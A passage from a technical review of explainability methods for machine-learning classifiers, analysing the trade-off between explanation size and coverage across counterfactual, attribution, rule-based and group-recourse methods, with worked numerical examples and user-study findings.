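Li and colleagues write in their introduction that the explanations turn diseased recordings into normal ones with 43% to 58% coverage, but the table in their results counts normal recordings that the classifier had misread as diseased. The two tasks differ because removing a false alarm may take only a small change to the recording, while removing a correct diagnosis may mean replacing real signs of disease. The coverage of explanations for correct diagnoses remains unmeasured. UniCoMTE's average size of 2.93 segments comes mostly from correct diagnoses, so the coverage and size figures describe different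 groups of predictions.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct diagnoses of mislabelled recordings. To find enough errors, Li and colleagues held 3,000 recordings out of the training data and added them to the original test set. Cardiologists had labelled the original test set by consensus, but a partly automatic process had labelled the training data. The classifier never wrongly diagnosed first-degree block or atrial fibrillation on the original test set, so all 57 errors of those two kinds must come from the added recordings. If some of their labels are wrong, the classifier correctly detected an abnormality in those recordings, and an edit that "corrects" its prediction makes it worse.

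A segment covers a fixed stretch of a recording, but heartbeats fall at different moments in different patients. Copying a segment into another recording may therefore cut a beat in half, unless the segment spans the whole trace. If the break in the trace caused the classifier to change its prediction, coverage would still count the flip.

### Classes that edits rarely reach

CoMTE's coverage varied widely with the pair of classes and the direction of the error. Coverage was 1.00 when the forest mislabelled processor faults as cache faults, but 0.37 when it mislabelled cache faults as processor faults. This may be because some classes are harder to reach by editing. Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Transition Graphs*, mapped this difficulty for a set of hand movements. Thirty-four volunteers wore a glove that recorded their finger-joint angles while they performed six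 tasks, such as opening a clothes peg or turning a cube.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of the 15 pairs of movements. They chose three typical recordings of each movement and used four methods to try to edit recordings of one movement so that the classifier labelled them as the other. In the graph of the results, each movement is a point, and the strength of the link between two points is the share of attempts that succeeded. Over 13,500 attempts, link strength ranged from 0.08 to 0.56.

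Each typical recording received its own edit, so these numbers measure validity for each class pair, not coverage. They are still relevant to coverage, because an edit that rarely works on the recording it was made for is unlikely to work on others. The graph also merges the two directions of each link. Doing the same with the supercomputer results would have hidden the difference between 1.00 and 0.37.

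The links depend heavily on the editing method. Two methods that copied material from recordings of the target movement succeeded in 19% and 30% of attempts, while two gradient-based methods, which compute new values, succeeded in 84% and 83%. The gradient-based methods crossed the most difficult boundaries by producing recordings far from any typical example of the target movement, so a high flip rate for computed edits may be weak evidence about real data. Copying didn't guarantee realism either. In one example, a copying method produced physically implausible finger movements and still failed to change the label. Because 90% of the attempts used copied material, the combined links mostly reflect what copying can achieve. CoMTE also copies real values, but it can cross a boundary by substituting every variable if necessary, which the two copying methods could not do.

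Zaidi and colleagues also report that the movements the classifiers separated most accurately tended to be the hardest to turn into one another. The correlation was weak (−0.37) and, with only 15 pairs, could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.18$). Two pairs with the same accuracy of 0.989 had links of 0.11 and 0.49, so a classifier's accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how well edits will work.

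### Trying attributions on other cases

Neither Ates and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report the coverage of LIME or SHAP, although the UniCoMTE abstract claims an advantage over existing methods in applicability. To measure it, a researcher could take replacement values from CoMTE's distractor, as in a flip test on the source case. For a fair comparison, the researcher would replace as many of SHAP's highest-ranked series as CoMTE replaced, then repeat the substitution in the condition's other cases.

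CoMTE wouldn't necessarily have higher coverage than SHAP. In the example of the five computers, SHAP can explain the total of the readings with the distractor as its reference point. Each reading's score is then the amount by which it exceeds 2. The highest-ranked readings are exactly those in the smallest explanations, so SHAP's coverage would also be 25%.

Some tests of whether attributions generalise do not flip any predictions. Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, examined whether attributions for a classifier of handwritten digits follow a rule that a second neural network can learn. For each attribution method, Tan trained an autoencoder to produce the method's map of scores from an image, then compared its output with the real maps for new images. Erratic maps follow no rule, so the autoencoder cannot learn them. A method that gave every digit the same map would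 be easy to learn but useless, so Tan multiplied learnability by a second score, which is higher when maps for the same digit resemble each other more than maps for different digits do.

LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that needs no access to the model's internals, both scored 0.479. The gradient-based methods scored between 0.196 and 0.330, and random maps scored 0.019. LIME's score rose from 0.031 with 10 altered copies of each image to 0.536 with 500, which makes sense because its maps are noisy when it has few copies to learn from.

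When Tan removed noise in another way, by averaging plain gradient maps over many noisy versions of each image, the maps' score rose from 0.241 to 0.514, above LIME's 0.479. The score therefore largely measures consistency, and does not measure whether the highlighted pixels influence the classifier. A map that copied the ink of each digit would be easy to learn and would differ between digits, so it would probably score well without explaining anything.

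Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared explanations with the model's own predictions. If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, they argue, someone should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they calculate the scores of many training cases and plot each feature's scores against its values. Averaging the points in 20 bins gives a curve $c_j$ for each feature $j$. To predict a new case, they read off each curve at the case's own value and add up the results:

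$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_{j} c_j(x_j)$$

The constant $\alpha_0$ sets the overall level. The $R^2$ score measures how well $g$ matches the model's predictions on unseen data. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means $g$ does no better than always predicting the average.

LIME's scores go through the same procedure. The other two methods produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction when one feature is set to each value in turn and the others keep their values from the data. Accumulated local effects adds up the changes in the prediction over small steps of the feature, which avoids unrealistic combinations of values. The table gives average results for 13 real data sets and four kinds of model.

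| Method | $R^2$ | After shuffling each curve | After refitting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

Shuffling keeps the sizes of a feature's effects but assigns them to the wrong values. All four methods then did worse than the average prediction, so the content of the explanations affects the test results. LIME gained most from refitting, which gives each curve its own weight. This suggests that LIME's curves had roughly the right shape but the wrong scale.

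SHAP's lead depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best summary of the model among those that treat each feature separately. SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence, by 0.005, on five artificial data sets with independent features, but better by 0.096 on the real data, where features are related. A ranking from one kind of data may therefore not hold for another, and the 839 series from a supercomputer are not independent.

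A simpler way of applying SHAP to new cases is to average the SHAP totals of nearby training cases and add the base value. Because a case's SHAP scores always add up to its prediction minus the base value, this is the same as averaging the neighbours' predictions, so the explanation makes no difference to the result. Selbæk and Hammer point out that invented scores with the same totals would do equally well.

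Rebuilding predictions and counting flips can lead to different conclusions, because the sum of curves leaves out interactions between features. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and labels the case by the sign of the product. The average product is zero whatever the value of either input, so every curve is flat and $R^2$ is zero. Yet changing the first input to −1 flips the label of every (1, 1) case. The same edit leaves the (−1, −1) cases unchanged, so its coverage is about 50%.

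Selbæk and Hammer also damaged explanations with noise or shuffling and checked whether existing measures could distinguish them from the intact versions. Their own measure ranked the intact version higher 97% of the time. Entropy and the Gini index, which reward scores concentrated on few features, did so only 32% and 35% of the time, because noise tends to inflate a few features and make the explanation look simpler. The rebuilding test, by contrast, can give a high score to an explanation that spreads its information over forty features, which Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge would be useless to a practitioner.

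## The trade-off between size and coverage

A coverage figure means little without the size of the edit, because an explanation can score well simply by being long. The test that rebuilds a model's predictions has the same weakness. Coverage is 0% when an edit replaces no variables and 100% when it replaces all of them, since every case then becomes the distractor. Replacing every variable is useless as an explanation, because an engineer would learn from it only that a computer would look healthy if all its readings came from a healthy computer.

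### Between the two ends

Computer A, one of the five false alarms, illustrates the cases in between. Its readings are 7, 3, 2 and 2, the distractor's are all 2, and a total above 10 means "fault". The table shows the effect of replacing more and more of A's readings with the distractor's and making the same edit in B, C, D and E. For comparison, the last column gives the average coverage over all sets of readings of the same size.

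| Readings replaced | Size | Coverage | Average for that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1st | 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1st and 2nd | 2 | 75% | 33% |
| 1st, 2nd and 3rd | 3 | 75% | 69% |
| 1st, 2nd and 4th | 3 | 100% | 69% |
| All four | 4 | 100% | 100% |

Replacing both the first and second readings triples the coverage of replacing the first alone, because it also corrects C and D. Replacing the third as well corrects nothing more, but replacing the fourth instead of the third corrects E, whose total falls to exactly 10.

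One edit dominates another if it is at least as good on both size and coverage and better on at least one of them. Replacing the first two readings dominates replacing the first three, because it has the same coverage with one reading fewer. Replacing the first, second and fourth dominates replacing all four. The undominated edits form a size-coverage curve, with coverages of 0%, 25%, 75% and 100% at sizes zero, one, two and three. An engineer might choose the edit of size two because it is quick to read, or the edit of size three to account for every false alarm.

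The lead over the average set is 42 points at size two but zero at size four, where every method scores 100%. A fair comparison therefore compares two methods at the same size or across their whole curves of coverage against size. UniCoMTE's published figures don't give a point on such a curve, because its size and coverage are reported for different groups of predictions.

On real data, a longer edit can have lower coverage than a shorter one that it contains. Coverage never falls in the table because none of the five computers has a reading below the distractor's 2, so a replacement can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. Suppose a sixth computer has readings of 7, 2, 0 and 5, a total of 14. Replacing the first reading lowers the total to 9 and flips the label. Replacing the third as well raises that reading from 0 to 2 and the total to 11, which undoes the flip.

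### Why a margin may help other cases

The computer example suggests why coverage might benefit from CoMTE's target probability of 0.95, which lies well beyond the point where the label changes. After the same edit, A and any other computer have identical values in the replaced readings, so they differ only in the readings that the edit left alone. Computer $i$ flips if

$$\sum_{j \notin S} (x_{ij} - x_{Aj}) \leq 10 - T_A$$

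where $S$ is the set of replaced readings, $x_{ij}$ is reading $j$ of computer $i$, and $T_A$ is A's total after the edit. The right-hand side is A's margin, the distance by which it has passed the boundary. The left-hand side is the amount by which the other computer's untouched readings exceed A's.

Replacing the first reading brings A's total to 9, a margin of 1. D's untouched readings add up to 10 and A's to 7. That difference of 3 is larger than the margin, so D doesn't flip. Replacing the second reading as well brings A's total to 8, a margin of 2. D's untouched readings now add up to 4, the same as A's, so D flips too. The second replacement helped because it doubled the margin and removed the reading on which A and D differed most.

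A search that stopped at the first flip would return only A's first reading, which has a coverage of 25%. Requiring a margin, here a total of 8 or less, would add the second reading and raise the coverage to 75%.

This is an inference from a classifier that adds up its inputs. A random forest doesn't do that, so a probability of 0.95 might not allow the same amount of variation between cases. A direct test would be to rerun CoMTE with targets between 0.5 and 0.95 and compare size and coverage.

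### Rules that cover less as they grow

The relation between size and coverage is reversed for explanations that describe when a prediction stays the same instead of how to change it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, introduced such explanations in the form of if-then rules called anchors. They give the example of a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. If the person's education ended at or before high school, the model almost always predicts a lower income, whatever the other features are.

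For a rule, coverage is the share of cases that meet its conditions. A rule also needs precision, the share of cases meeting its conditions that receive the same prediction:

$$\text{Precision}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(z \mid c,\, x)}\bigl[\mathbb{1}(f(z) = f(x))\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the case being explained, $c$ is the set of conditions, and $z$ is a random case that meets them. Ribeiro and colleagues use a rule's length as a proxy for the reader's effort, and look for the shortest rule whose precision is at least $1 - \epsilon$. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.05 in most of their experiments.

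Short rules have the highest coverage because each added condition can only remove cases. Precision usually requires more conditions, so it conflicts with both small size and high coverage. For example, a rule with no conditions covers everyone but is seldom precise, while a rule that lists all of a person's details is perfectly precise but may cover only that person.

Computer D, with readings of 5, 6, 2 and 2, shows the reversal. The rule "first reading at least 5" covers A, B and D, but it doesn't guarantee a fault label, since a computer with readings of 5, 0, 0 and 0 would be healthy. If readings can't be negative, adding "second reading at least 6" guarantees a total of at least 11, but then the rule covers only D. If we explain D with an edit instead, replacing the same two readings corrects four of the five computers.

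Finding the exact shortest rule isn't feasible, so the search adds one condition at a time. At each step it samples cases that meet the rule so far and picks the condition that gives the highest precision, using statistical bounds to decide when it has sampled enough. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on the income data and on records of hospital readmissions, with a model of 400 decision trees for each. The two anchors that together covered the most cases applied to 65% of the input space for income and 81% for readmissions. They acknowledge that these models behave simply over much of their input, which suits anchors.

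They also found that anchors were more precise than LIME at every level of coverage. An anchor has the advantage of being a rule, so a reader can see where it applies. LIME doesn't specify which other cases its weights apply to, so they had to assume that a LIME explanation covered every case within a chosen distance, and LIME's score depends on that assumption.

Logic-based explanations guarantee the prediction for every case they cover, instead of having a precision of about 95%. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* starts with a set of a case's feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the values of the other features. No value can be dropped from this set without losing the guarantee. A rule made of exact values covers hardly any other cases, so the method widens each value into a range. A solver finds the nearest value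 at which the prediction could change, and the range stops just short of it.

Widening one range leaves less room for the others. The Onestep method widens each range as far as possible in turn, which may leave the later ones as single values. Twostep first widens every range by part of the available distance, such as a quarter, then uses the remaining room in a second pass. According to the abstract, Twostep improves coverage by up to 72.60% on average across data sets. That figure comes from one data set of glass samples, where the average rule for a neural network covered 2.52 of about 160 cases instead of 1.46.

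For neural networks trained on the five data sets with 13 or more features, the average rule from either method covered between 1.00 and 1.07 cases, including the case it explained. On blood-donation records, which have four features, the average rule covered between 150 and 162 of about 561 cases. The number of features in the data is not the length of the rule, so this isn't direct evidence that longer rules cover fewer cases, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. If each condition independently admits 80% of cases, two conditions admit 64% and ten admit 11%.

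### Why long explanations seldom recur

An explanation can also generalise by recurring across cases. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* measures this for image classifiers. Its explanations are sets of concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest", that researchers can locate in a network's internal representation and erase. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the label. An abductive explanation is a minimal set that preserves the label when all other concepts are erased.

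Its measure, Generalizability@K, compares the $K$ most frequent explanations in two random halves of a group of images. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the two lists,

$$\text{Generalizability@K} = \frac{|T_1 \cap T_2|}{|T_1 \cup T_2|}$$

If each half has a list of five explanations and the lists share three, there are seven different explanations in all and the score is 3/7, or 0.43.

Long explanations score lower partly because only exact matches count. If the most common explanation is "harbour, bay, boat" in one half and "harbour, bay, ship" in the other, Generalizability@1 is zero. There are also far more possible long explanations, so the count can be split among more of them. Two of the classifiers had a vocabulary of 300 concepts, which allows 300 explanations of size one, 44,850 of size two and about 4.5 million of size three. Long explanations may therefore score low because the matching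 is strict as well as because the images really differ. A softer measure could give partial credit for shared concepts.

The same work found that explanations made up of one or two concepts each applied to more images than explanations made up of three or more. This is because a set of concepts counts as an explanation of an image only if no smaller set within it also explains it. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the size-coverage curve, on which longer edits flip more cases.

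Of the five computers, replacing readings 1 and 2 flips A, B, C and D. But replacing reading 1 alone is enough for A and B, and reading 2 alone is enough for C, so under this rule the pair is a minimal explanation for only one of the four, D.

| Readings replaced | Computers flipped | Computers for which the set is minimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 1st and 2nd | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

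The longer explanation is twice as general as the shorter one by the first count, but half as general by the second. Counting minimal sets shows which short reasons are common, whereas counting flips shows how many cases one edit would change, so the finding about short concept sets is not evidence that short edits have higher coverage. The algorithms also assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original label, which rules out reversals like the one in the sixth computer.

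### A few explanations for many cases

A single edit with high coverage may have to be long, so another option is to use several short ones. The explanations of D and E use two replacements each and together correct all five computers, whereas a single edit that corrects all five needs three replacements. However, with two explanations, the engineer must read both and know which one applies to which computer.

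Choosing the $K$ explanations from a long list that together cover the most cases is an NP-hard problem known as maximum coverage. The usual approach is greedy selection, which starts with the explanation that covers the most cases and then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most remaining cases until it has $K$.

Greedy selection can miss the best choice. Suppose there are six cases and three explanations. The first explanation covers cases 1 to 4, the second covers cases 1, 2 and 5, and the third covers cases 3, 4 and 6. With $K = 2$, greedy selection starts with the first explanation because it covers the most cases, and can then add only one more case. The second and third explanations together cover all six.

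It can't do much worse than this, however. Suppose the best $K$ explanations cover $N$ cases, and greedy selection has so far covered fewer. The best $K$ would make up the whole shortfall between them, so at least one of them covers at least $1/K$ of it. Greedy selection picks something at least as good, which leaves at most a share $1 - 1/K$ of the shortfall. After $K$ steps,

$$\text{cases covered} \geq \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^K\right] N \geq \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) N \approx 0.63\,N$$

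The guarantee is 75% of the best possible result for two explanations and 65% for ten. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can improve on the general guarantee of 63%, which holds for any number of explanations.

The guarantee compares greedy selection only with the best choice from the same list, so it doesn't ensure a good result when all the explanations on the list are poor. It also doesn't carry over to building one edit variable by variable, because the argument for it requires that an item's contribution never grows as the selection grows. Explanations picked from a list meet this condition, since a case already covered can't count twice, but variables don't. For example, replacing reading 3 or reading 4 alone flips none of the five computers, but replacing both corrects E.

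In practice, a short list of explanations can often cover many cases. The work on concepts greedily selected explanations of four kinds of image-classifier behaviour, such as correctly recognising cars or mistaking lakes for pasture. For each behaviour, five or fewer explanations accounted for every image with at least one of the methods for erasing concepts.

In *COMRECGC*, Fournier and Medya (2025) apply greedy selection to classifiers of graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms joined by bonds. They call a change that turns a rejected graph into an accepted one a recourse. The same change can look different in different molecules, so they represent each graph as a point in a 64-dimensional space and each recourse as an arrow from the original graph to the changed one. Two recourses count as common if both arrows lie within a small distance of a shared central arrow. One common recourse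 they found removes a nitrogen dioxide group, which stops the classifier from labelling the molecules as causing mutations.

The objective is to cover as many rejected graphs as possible with at most $R$ common recourses. Size is the number of recourses, not the number of atoms or bonds each one changes. Coverage is the share of rejected graphs that at least one chosen recourse turns into an accepted graph. A distance limit prevents the trivial solution of turning every molecule into the same accepted one. On three of the four data sets, the number of edits may not exceed about 10% of the atoms and bonds in the two graphs combined.

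COMRECGC finds accepted graphs by running a random walk from several rejected graphs at once and trying to make similar changes to all of them. It then clusters similar recourses and chooses among the clusters greedily. The table compares it with GCFExplainer, an earlier method that looks for accepted graphs close to many rejected ones.

| Data set | COMRECGC, 10 recourses | COMRECGC, 100 recourses | GCFExplainer, 100 recourses |
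|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 (anticancer activity) | 26.1% | 42.9% | 21.4% |
| Mutagenicity | 39.4% | 51.8% | 20.6% |
| AIDS (activity against HIV) | 15.2% | 34.7% | 14.2% |
| Proteins (enzyme or not) | 18.0% | 46.4% | 32.8% |

Increasing the number of recourses from 10 to 100 raised coverage by 12 to 28 percentage points, so the later recourses added much less on average than the first ten. Even 100 recourses left about half of the graphs or more uncovered, partly because of the distance limit. As Fournier and Medya acknowledge, the lead over GCFExplainer is unsurprising because no earlier method was designed to find common recourses.

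The guarantee also weakens if the researchers add a second limit, on how many accepted graphs the recourses may come from. The best they can then prove is $1 - e^{-1/R}$, and only under an extra condition. With 100 recourses that is about 1%, so they rely on the random walk for this version instead.

### One change shared by a group

*Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) builds coverage into the search for a single explanation. The idea came from dairy farmers trying out a model that predicts udder infections. They often saw several similar cows with the same prediction, and a different counterfactual for each would have obscured what the cows had in common.

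The method starts with a case and its nearest neighbours in the same predicted class, five cases in total. It generates an ordinary counterfactual for each and finds which features change most often. Then it takes new values for those features from real cases of the opposite class, substitutes them into all five cases, and keeps the values that change the prediction for the most cases. On census data, one explanation might be that Tom, Mary and Joe would all have earned over $50,000 if they had worked 50 hours a week and held a bachelor's degree. Every explanation in Warren and colleagues' user study changed exactly two features, so size was fixed and the search could focus on coverage.

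For the five computers, the first step would count reading 1 in three of the smallest explanations, reading 2 in two, and readings 3 and 4 in one each. A group explanation of size two would therefore replace readings 1 and 2 and flip four of the five computers. The vote works well here, but it happens before the method measures coverage, so it could miss a pair of features that few individual explanations use but that would flip the whole group.

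GLOBE-CE, by Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, finds one direction of change for all cases and lets each case move along it as far as necessary. In the computer example, the direction might be to lower readings 1 and 2 by equal amounts. Lowering both by 2 corrects A and C, while B needs only 1.5, D needs 2.5 and E needs 3. All five computers flip, including E, which stayed a false alarm when the edit set both readings to 2. The explanation still names two variables, but its coverage is higher because the amount can vary between cases. However, the reader has to work out the amount for each case, and E's first two readings would have to fall to zero.

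AReS, an older method by Rawal and Lakkaraju, uses rules to divide people into subgroups by their features and assigns each subgroup one action that should reverse an unfavourable decision. An auditor could then see, for example, that foreign workers had to raise their income by 20% to get a loan, while other applicants needed only 5%. *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues, 2026) describes AReS's objective as a weighted combination of how many people receive an action, how many predictions flip, how small the required changes are and how interpretable the rules are. In this literature, "coverage" usually means the share of people who receive any action, whether or not it works. The share whose prediction flips is closer to coverage as Ates and colleagues measure it.

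Besides requiring an arbitrary choice of weights, a weighted combination can make some undominated solutions unreachable. Suppose a search for A's explanation maximises coverage minus a penalty of $w$ points per reading. The edits of sizes zero to three score 0, $25 - w$, $75 - 2w$ and $100 - 3w$. The edit of size one beats the edit of size two only if $w$ is above 50, but its own score is then negative and the empty edit beats it. So no penalty selects the edit of size one, although it is the only valid explanation of that size and an engineer might well want it.

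### All the undominated solutions at once

Chatzis and colleagues avoid weights with a method called SOGAR, which returns every undominated solution and lets the user choose. Each solution is a decision tree that sorts people into groups by simple tests, with one action for each group. SOGAR minimises two totals, the number of people whose prediction fails to flip and the cost of the actions. The cost of an action $a$ for a person $x$ is

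$$c(a, x) = \max_j \bigl|Q_j(a(x)_j) - Q_j(x_j)\bigr|$$

where $Q_j$ converts a value of feature $j$ into its percentile in the population, on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving someone's income from the 40th to the 65th percentile costs 0.25.

The formula counts only the largest change, so changing three features by 0.25 each has the same cost as changing one by 0.25. Cost therefore doesn't measure size. SOGAR controls size with fixed limits, which by default allow up to three feature changes per action and up to eight groups per tree.

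The search is exact because total cost and total failures are both sums over the groups. SOGAR tries every action on a group that it doesn't divide further and keeps the undominated pairs of cost and failures. When it splits a group in two, it adds each undominated pair from one half to each from the other and discards the dominated sums. A dominated solution for one half can't be part of an undominated solution for the whole, so SOGAR can safely discard it early.

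Chatzis and colleagues also ran SOGAR with a limit of two features per action, so their results come close to giving two points on a size-coverage curve. For each limit, the table gives the share of people whose prediction flipped under the tree with the lowest sum of average cost and failure rate.

| Data set | Up to two features | Up to three features |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 92% | 97% |
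| Employee Attrition | 83% | 93% |
| Bank Marketing | 78% | 94% |
| Adult Income | 56% | 83% |

A third feature made little difference on German Credit but added 27 points on Adult Income. On Adult Income, extra groups mattered much less. Four groups flipped 80% of predictions, and eight and sixteen both flipped 83%, while the running time rose from 51 seconds to more than four hours. On Bank Marketing, the chosen tree had a lower cost with two features (0.14) than with three (0.19), so some of its failures may reflect a preference for low-cost actions rather than the limit on size.

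Seeing all the solutions can also change the result of an audit. On the Adult Income data, SOGAR found 4,142 undominated trees, and 96.4% of them gave women worse results than men on cost and failures combined. The gap was narrowest among trees that flipped the prediction for nearly everyone at a high cost. GLOBE-CE and GLANCE, another group method, each return a single solution in that region, so an auditor who used only one of them would underestimate the disparity.

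### One rule for everyone or one for each group

Chatzis and colleagues compared SOGAR with five other methods: AReS, GLOBE-CE, GLANCE, and two tree-based methods, CET and T-CREx. GLANCE clusters people and picks an action for each cluster. The table gives the results for one classifier on the Employee Attrition data.

| Method | Predictions flipped | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AReS | 3% | 0.02 |
| T-CREx (0.9 setting) | 28% | 0.33 |
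| CET | 83% | 0.40 |
| GLANCE | 98% | 0.56 |
| GLOBE-CE | 100% | 0.75 |
| SOGAR | 98% | 0.23 |

Real methods can thus fall near either end of the trade-off. AReS changed almost nothing and flipped almost nobody's prediction. GLOBE-CE flipped everyone's, but on average its largest change moved a feature across three quarters of the population. SOGAR's result is the best compromise, but the comparison favours it, because Chatzis and colleagues scored every method by the two quantities that SOGAR minimises and, from SOGAR's many solutions, reported the one with the lowest sum.

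*CEL*, a July 2026 benchmark by Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, gives a more neutral comparison. They ran 14 counterfactual methods on the same data sets and classifiers, and did not enter a method of their own for groups. They distinguish global methods, which look for one explanation for everyone, from group-wise methods, which explain each subgroup separately. The global methods they tested were AReS, GLOBE-CE and a version of GLANCE restricted to one group. The group-wise methods were T-CREx and ordinary GLANCE.

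AReS flipped only 17% of predictions on the Adult data. Furman and colleagues cite this as an example of "validity collapse", in which a single rule for a whole population fails for most of its members. They conclude that working with subgroups reduces the problem. They add that rules for subgroups can change fewer features, because each rule fits a less varied set of people.

Furman and colleagues' results don't support such a general conclusion about global methods. GLOBE-CE and the one-group version of GLANCE are also global, and both flipped all or nearly all predictions, while T-CREx, which is group-wise, had very low success rates. Elsewhere in the paper, they offer a better explanation, which is that AReS looks for one fixed change, while GLOBE-CE and GLANCE use a shared direction and let the amount of change vary. These results suggest that coverage depends less on how many groups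 a method uses than on how much of the change group members must share.

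## Whether people understand shorter explanations better

A longer edit often flips more predictions, so keeping explanations short can lower their coverage. The lower coverage is justified only if people understand short explanations better. Ates and colleagues assumed that people do, based on Miller's survey of social science.

### What Miller found about the number of causes

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller writes that people are adept at "selecting one or two causes" from a very large number. Ates and colleagues take this to show that people prefer one or two causes, but it describes what people do when they give an explanation. It doesn't establish that someone who receives an explanation understands two causes better than four.

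Explanations that name the same number of causes can differ greatly in how much they help, depending on which causes they name. Miller gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. "Faulty seals" is a better explanation than "there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although each names one cause and the explosion needed both. Oxygen is present at every launch, whereas faulty seals are unusual.

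Some of the experiments that Miller reviews support short explanations. Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and nauseous. One group read a single cause for a single symptom, such as a stomach virus for the nausea. Another group read three separate causes, one for each symptom, and a third group read that Cheryl was pregnant, which accounts for all three symptoms. People preferred the pregnancy to the three separate causes, which favours small size, and they preferred explanations that accounted for more symptoms, which is something like high coverage. Miller doesn't report which they preferred when size and coverage conflict, as they do between one cause for one symptom and three causes for all three.

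Tania Lombrozo suspected that people had chosen pregnancy because three illnesses at once seemed unlikely. In a similar experiment, she told some participants how common each disease was, and made the combination of diseases more likely than the single disease. People still leaned towards the single disease, though less strongly, and chose the combination only when it was much more likely.

Other findings favour longer explanations. People rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as a likelier reason for going to a restaurant than hunger alone, although two facts together can't be more probable than one of them. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people preferred explanations of everyday phenomena that combined several causes. It also cites a survey in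 which doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes, which is a problem for UniCoMTE because its intended readers are doctors.

### How many changes researchers recommend

Researchers who design counterfactual methods generally agree that an explanation should change few features, but they don't agree on how few. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 100 methods and found that most researchers don't commit to a number. The rest recommend anything from one or two changes to between 8 and 30. According to Keane and colleagues, researchers justify few changes by intuition, sometimes mentioning the limits of working memory in passing. Developers had tested only 21% of the methods on users, and had compared only 7% with another method in a user study.

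The early studies that found counterfactuals useful all used explanations with one change, so they can't show whether two or five would have worked better. According to Keane and colleagues, Maximilian Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests, varying the typical number of changes over several studies. People rated explanations with two or three changes as much better than those with one.

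Those results are ratings, and Keane and colleagues expect the best number to differ between tables, text and images. But if engineers have the same preference, CoMTE's allowance of three free substitutions makes more sense than searching for the smallest possible set. The trade-off with coverage would also be less severe, because a second change could raise both coverage and the engineer's satisfaction.

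### Using an explanation to predict the model

A person can like an explanation, or feel sure they understand it, and still be unable to predict what the model will do. Domnich and colleagues cite one study in which counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions compared with simpler explanations. They cite another in which counterfactuals improved people's predictions but did not reliably increase their trust. Prediction is a more convincing test of understanding than satisfaction or trust because each prediction is either right or wrong.

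*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people could use lists of if-then rules. Participants read that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens and learned which foods or medicines suited each one. They had no prior knowledge of the aliens, and every question concerned a different one, so they had to rely on the rules. They predicted the system's recommendation, checked a recommendation against the rules, or decided whether a recommendation would still be correct if one observation changed.

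The researchers wrote the rules by hand so they could control each kind of complexity. They varied the number of lines, the length of each line and how often the same condition appeared. They also varied the number of "cognitive chunks", which are newly defined concepts. For example, one rule might define "bad weather" as rain or snow, and later rules might use the term. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, and this pattern was consistent across the tasks and in both the food and medicine versions.

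Longer explanations mostly slowed people down. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), which describes earlier experiments of the same kind, adding lines had the largest effect on speed, and adding terms within a line had a smaller one. Accuracy tended to fall slightly as explanations grew. An engineer might therefore reach the same conclusion from a long explanation as from a short one, but take longer to do so.

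The effect of new concepts suggests that counting variables is only a rough measure of the effort needed to understand an explanation. An engineer who has never heard of huge pages, for example, must learn what they are to understand one of the two series in CoMTE's memory-leak explanation. Lage and colleagues also note that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once, by a 1956 estimate, but that one item can be a group of related things. The six network counters in another CoMTE explanation are one such group.

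*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) varied the number of features directly. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw a model that used two features, number of bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Within each group, some could see the model's formula and others could not. Both models predicted the same price for every apartment in the experiments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

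In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who could see the two-feature formula guessed best. This is good evidence that fewer variables help people predict a model's output, at least when they can see how the model uses them.

The advantage did not lead to better decisions. People who saw the two-feature formula did not follow the model significantly more closely than others, although the model's estimates were better than their own. Seeing a formula also made people worse at correcting the model when it priced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms far too high. The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from these odd layouts. When they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worst at guessing the model's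 prediction, following the model and estimating the price, though this comparison was not planned in advance.

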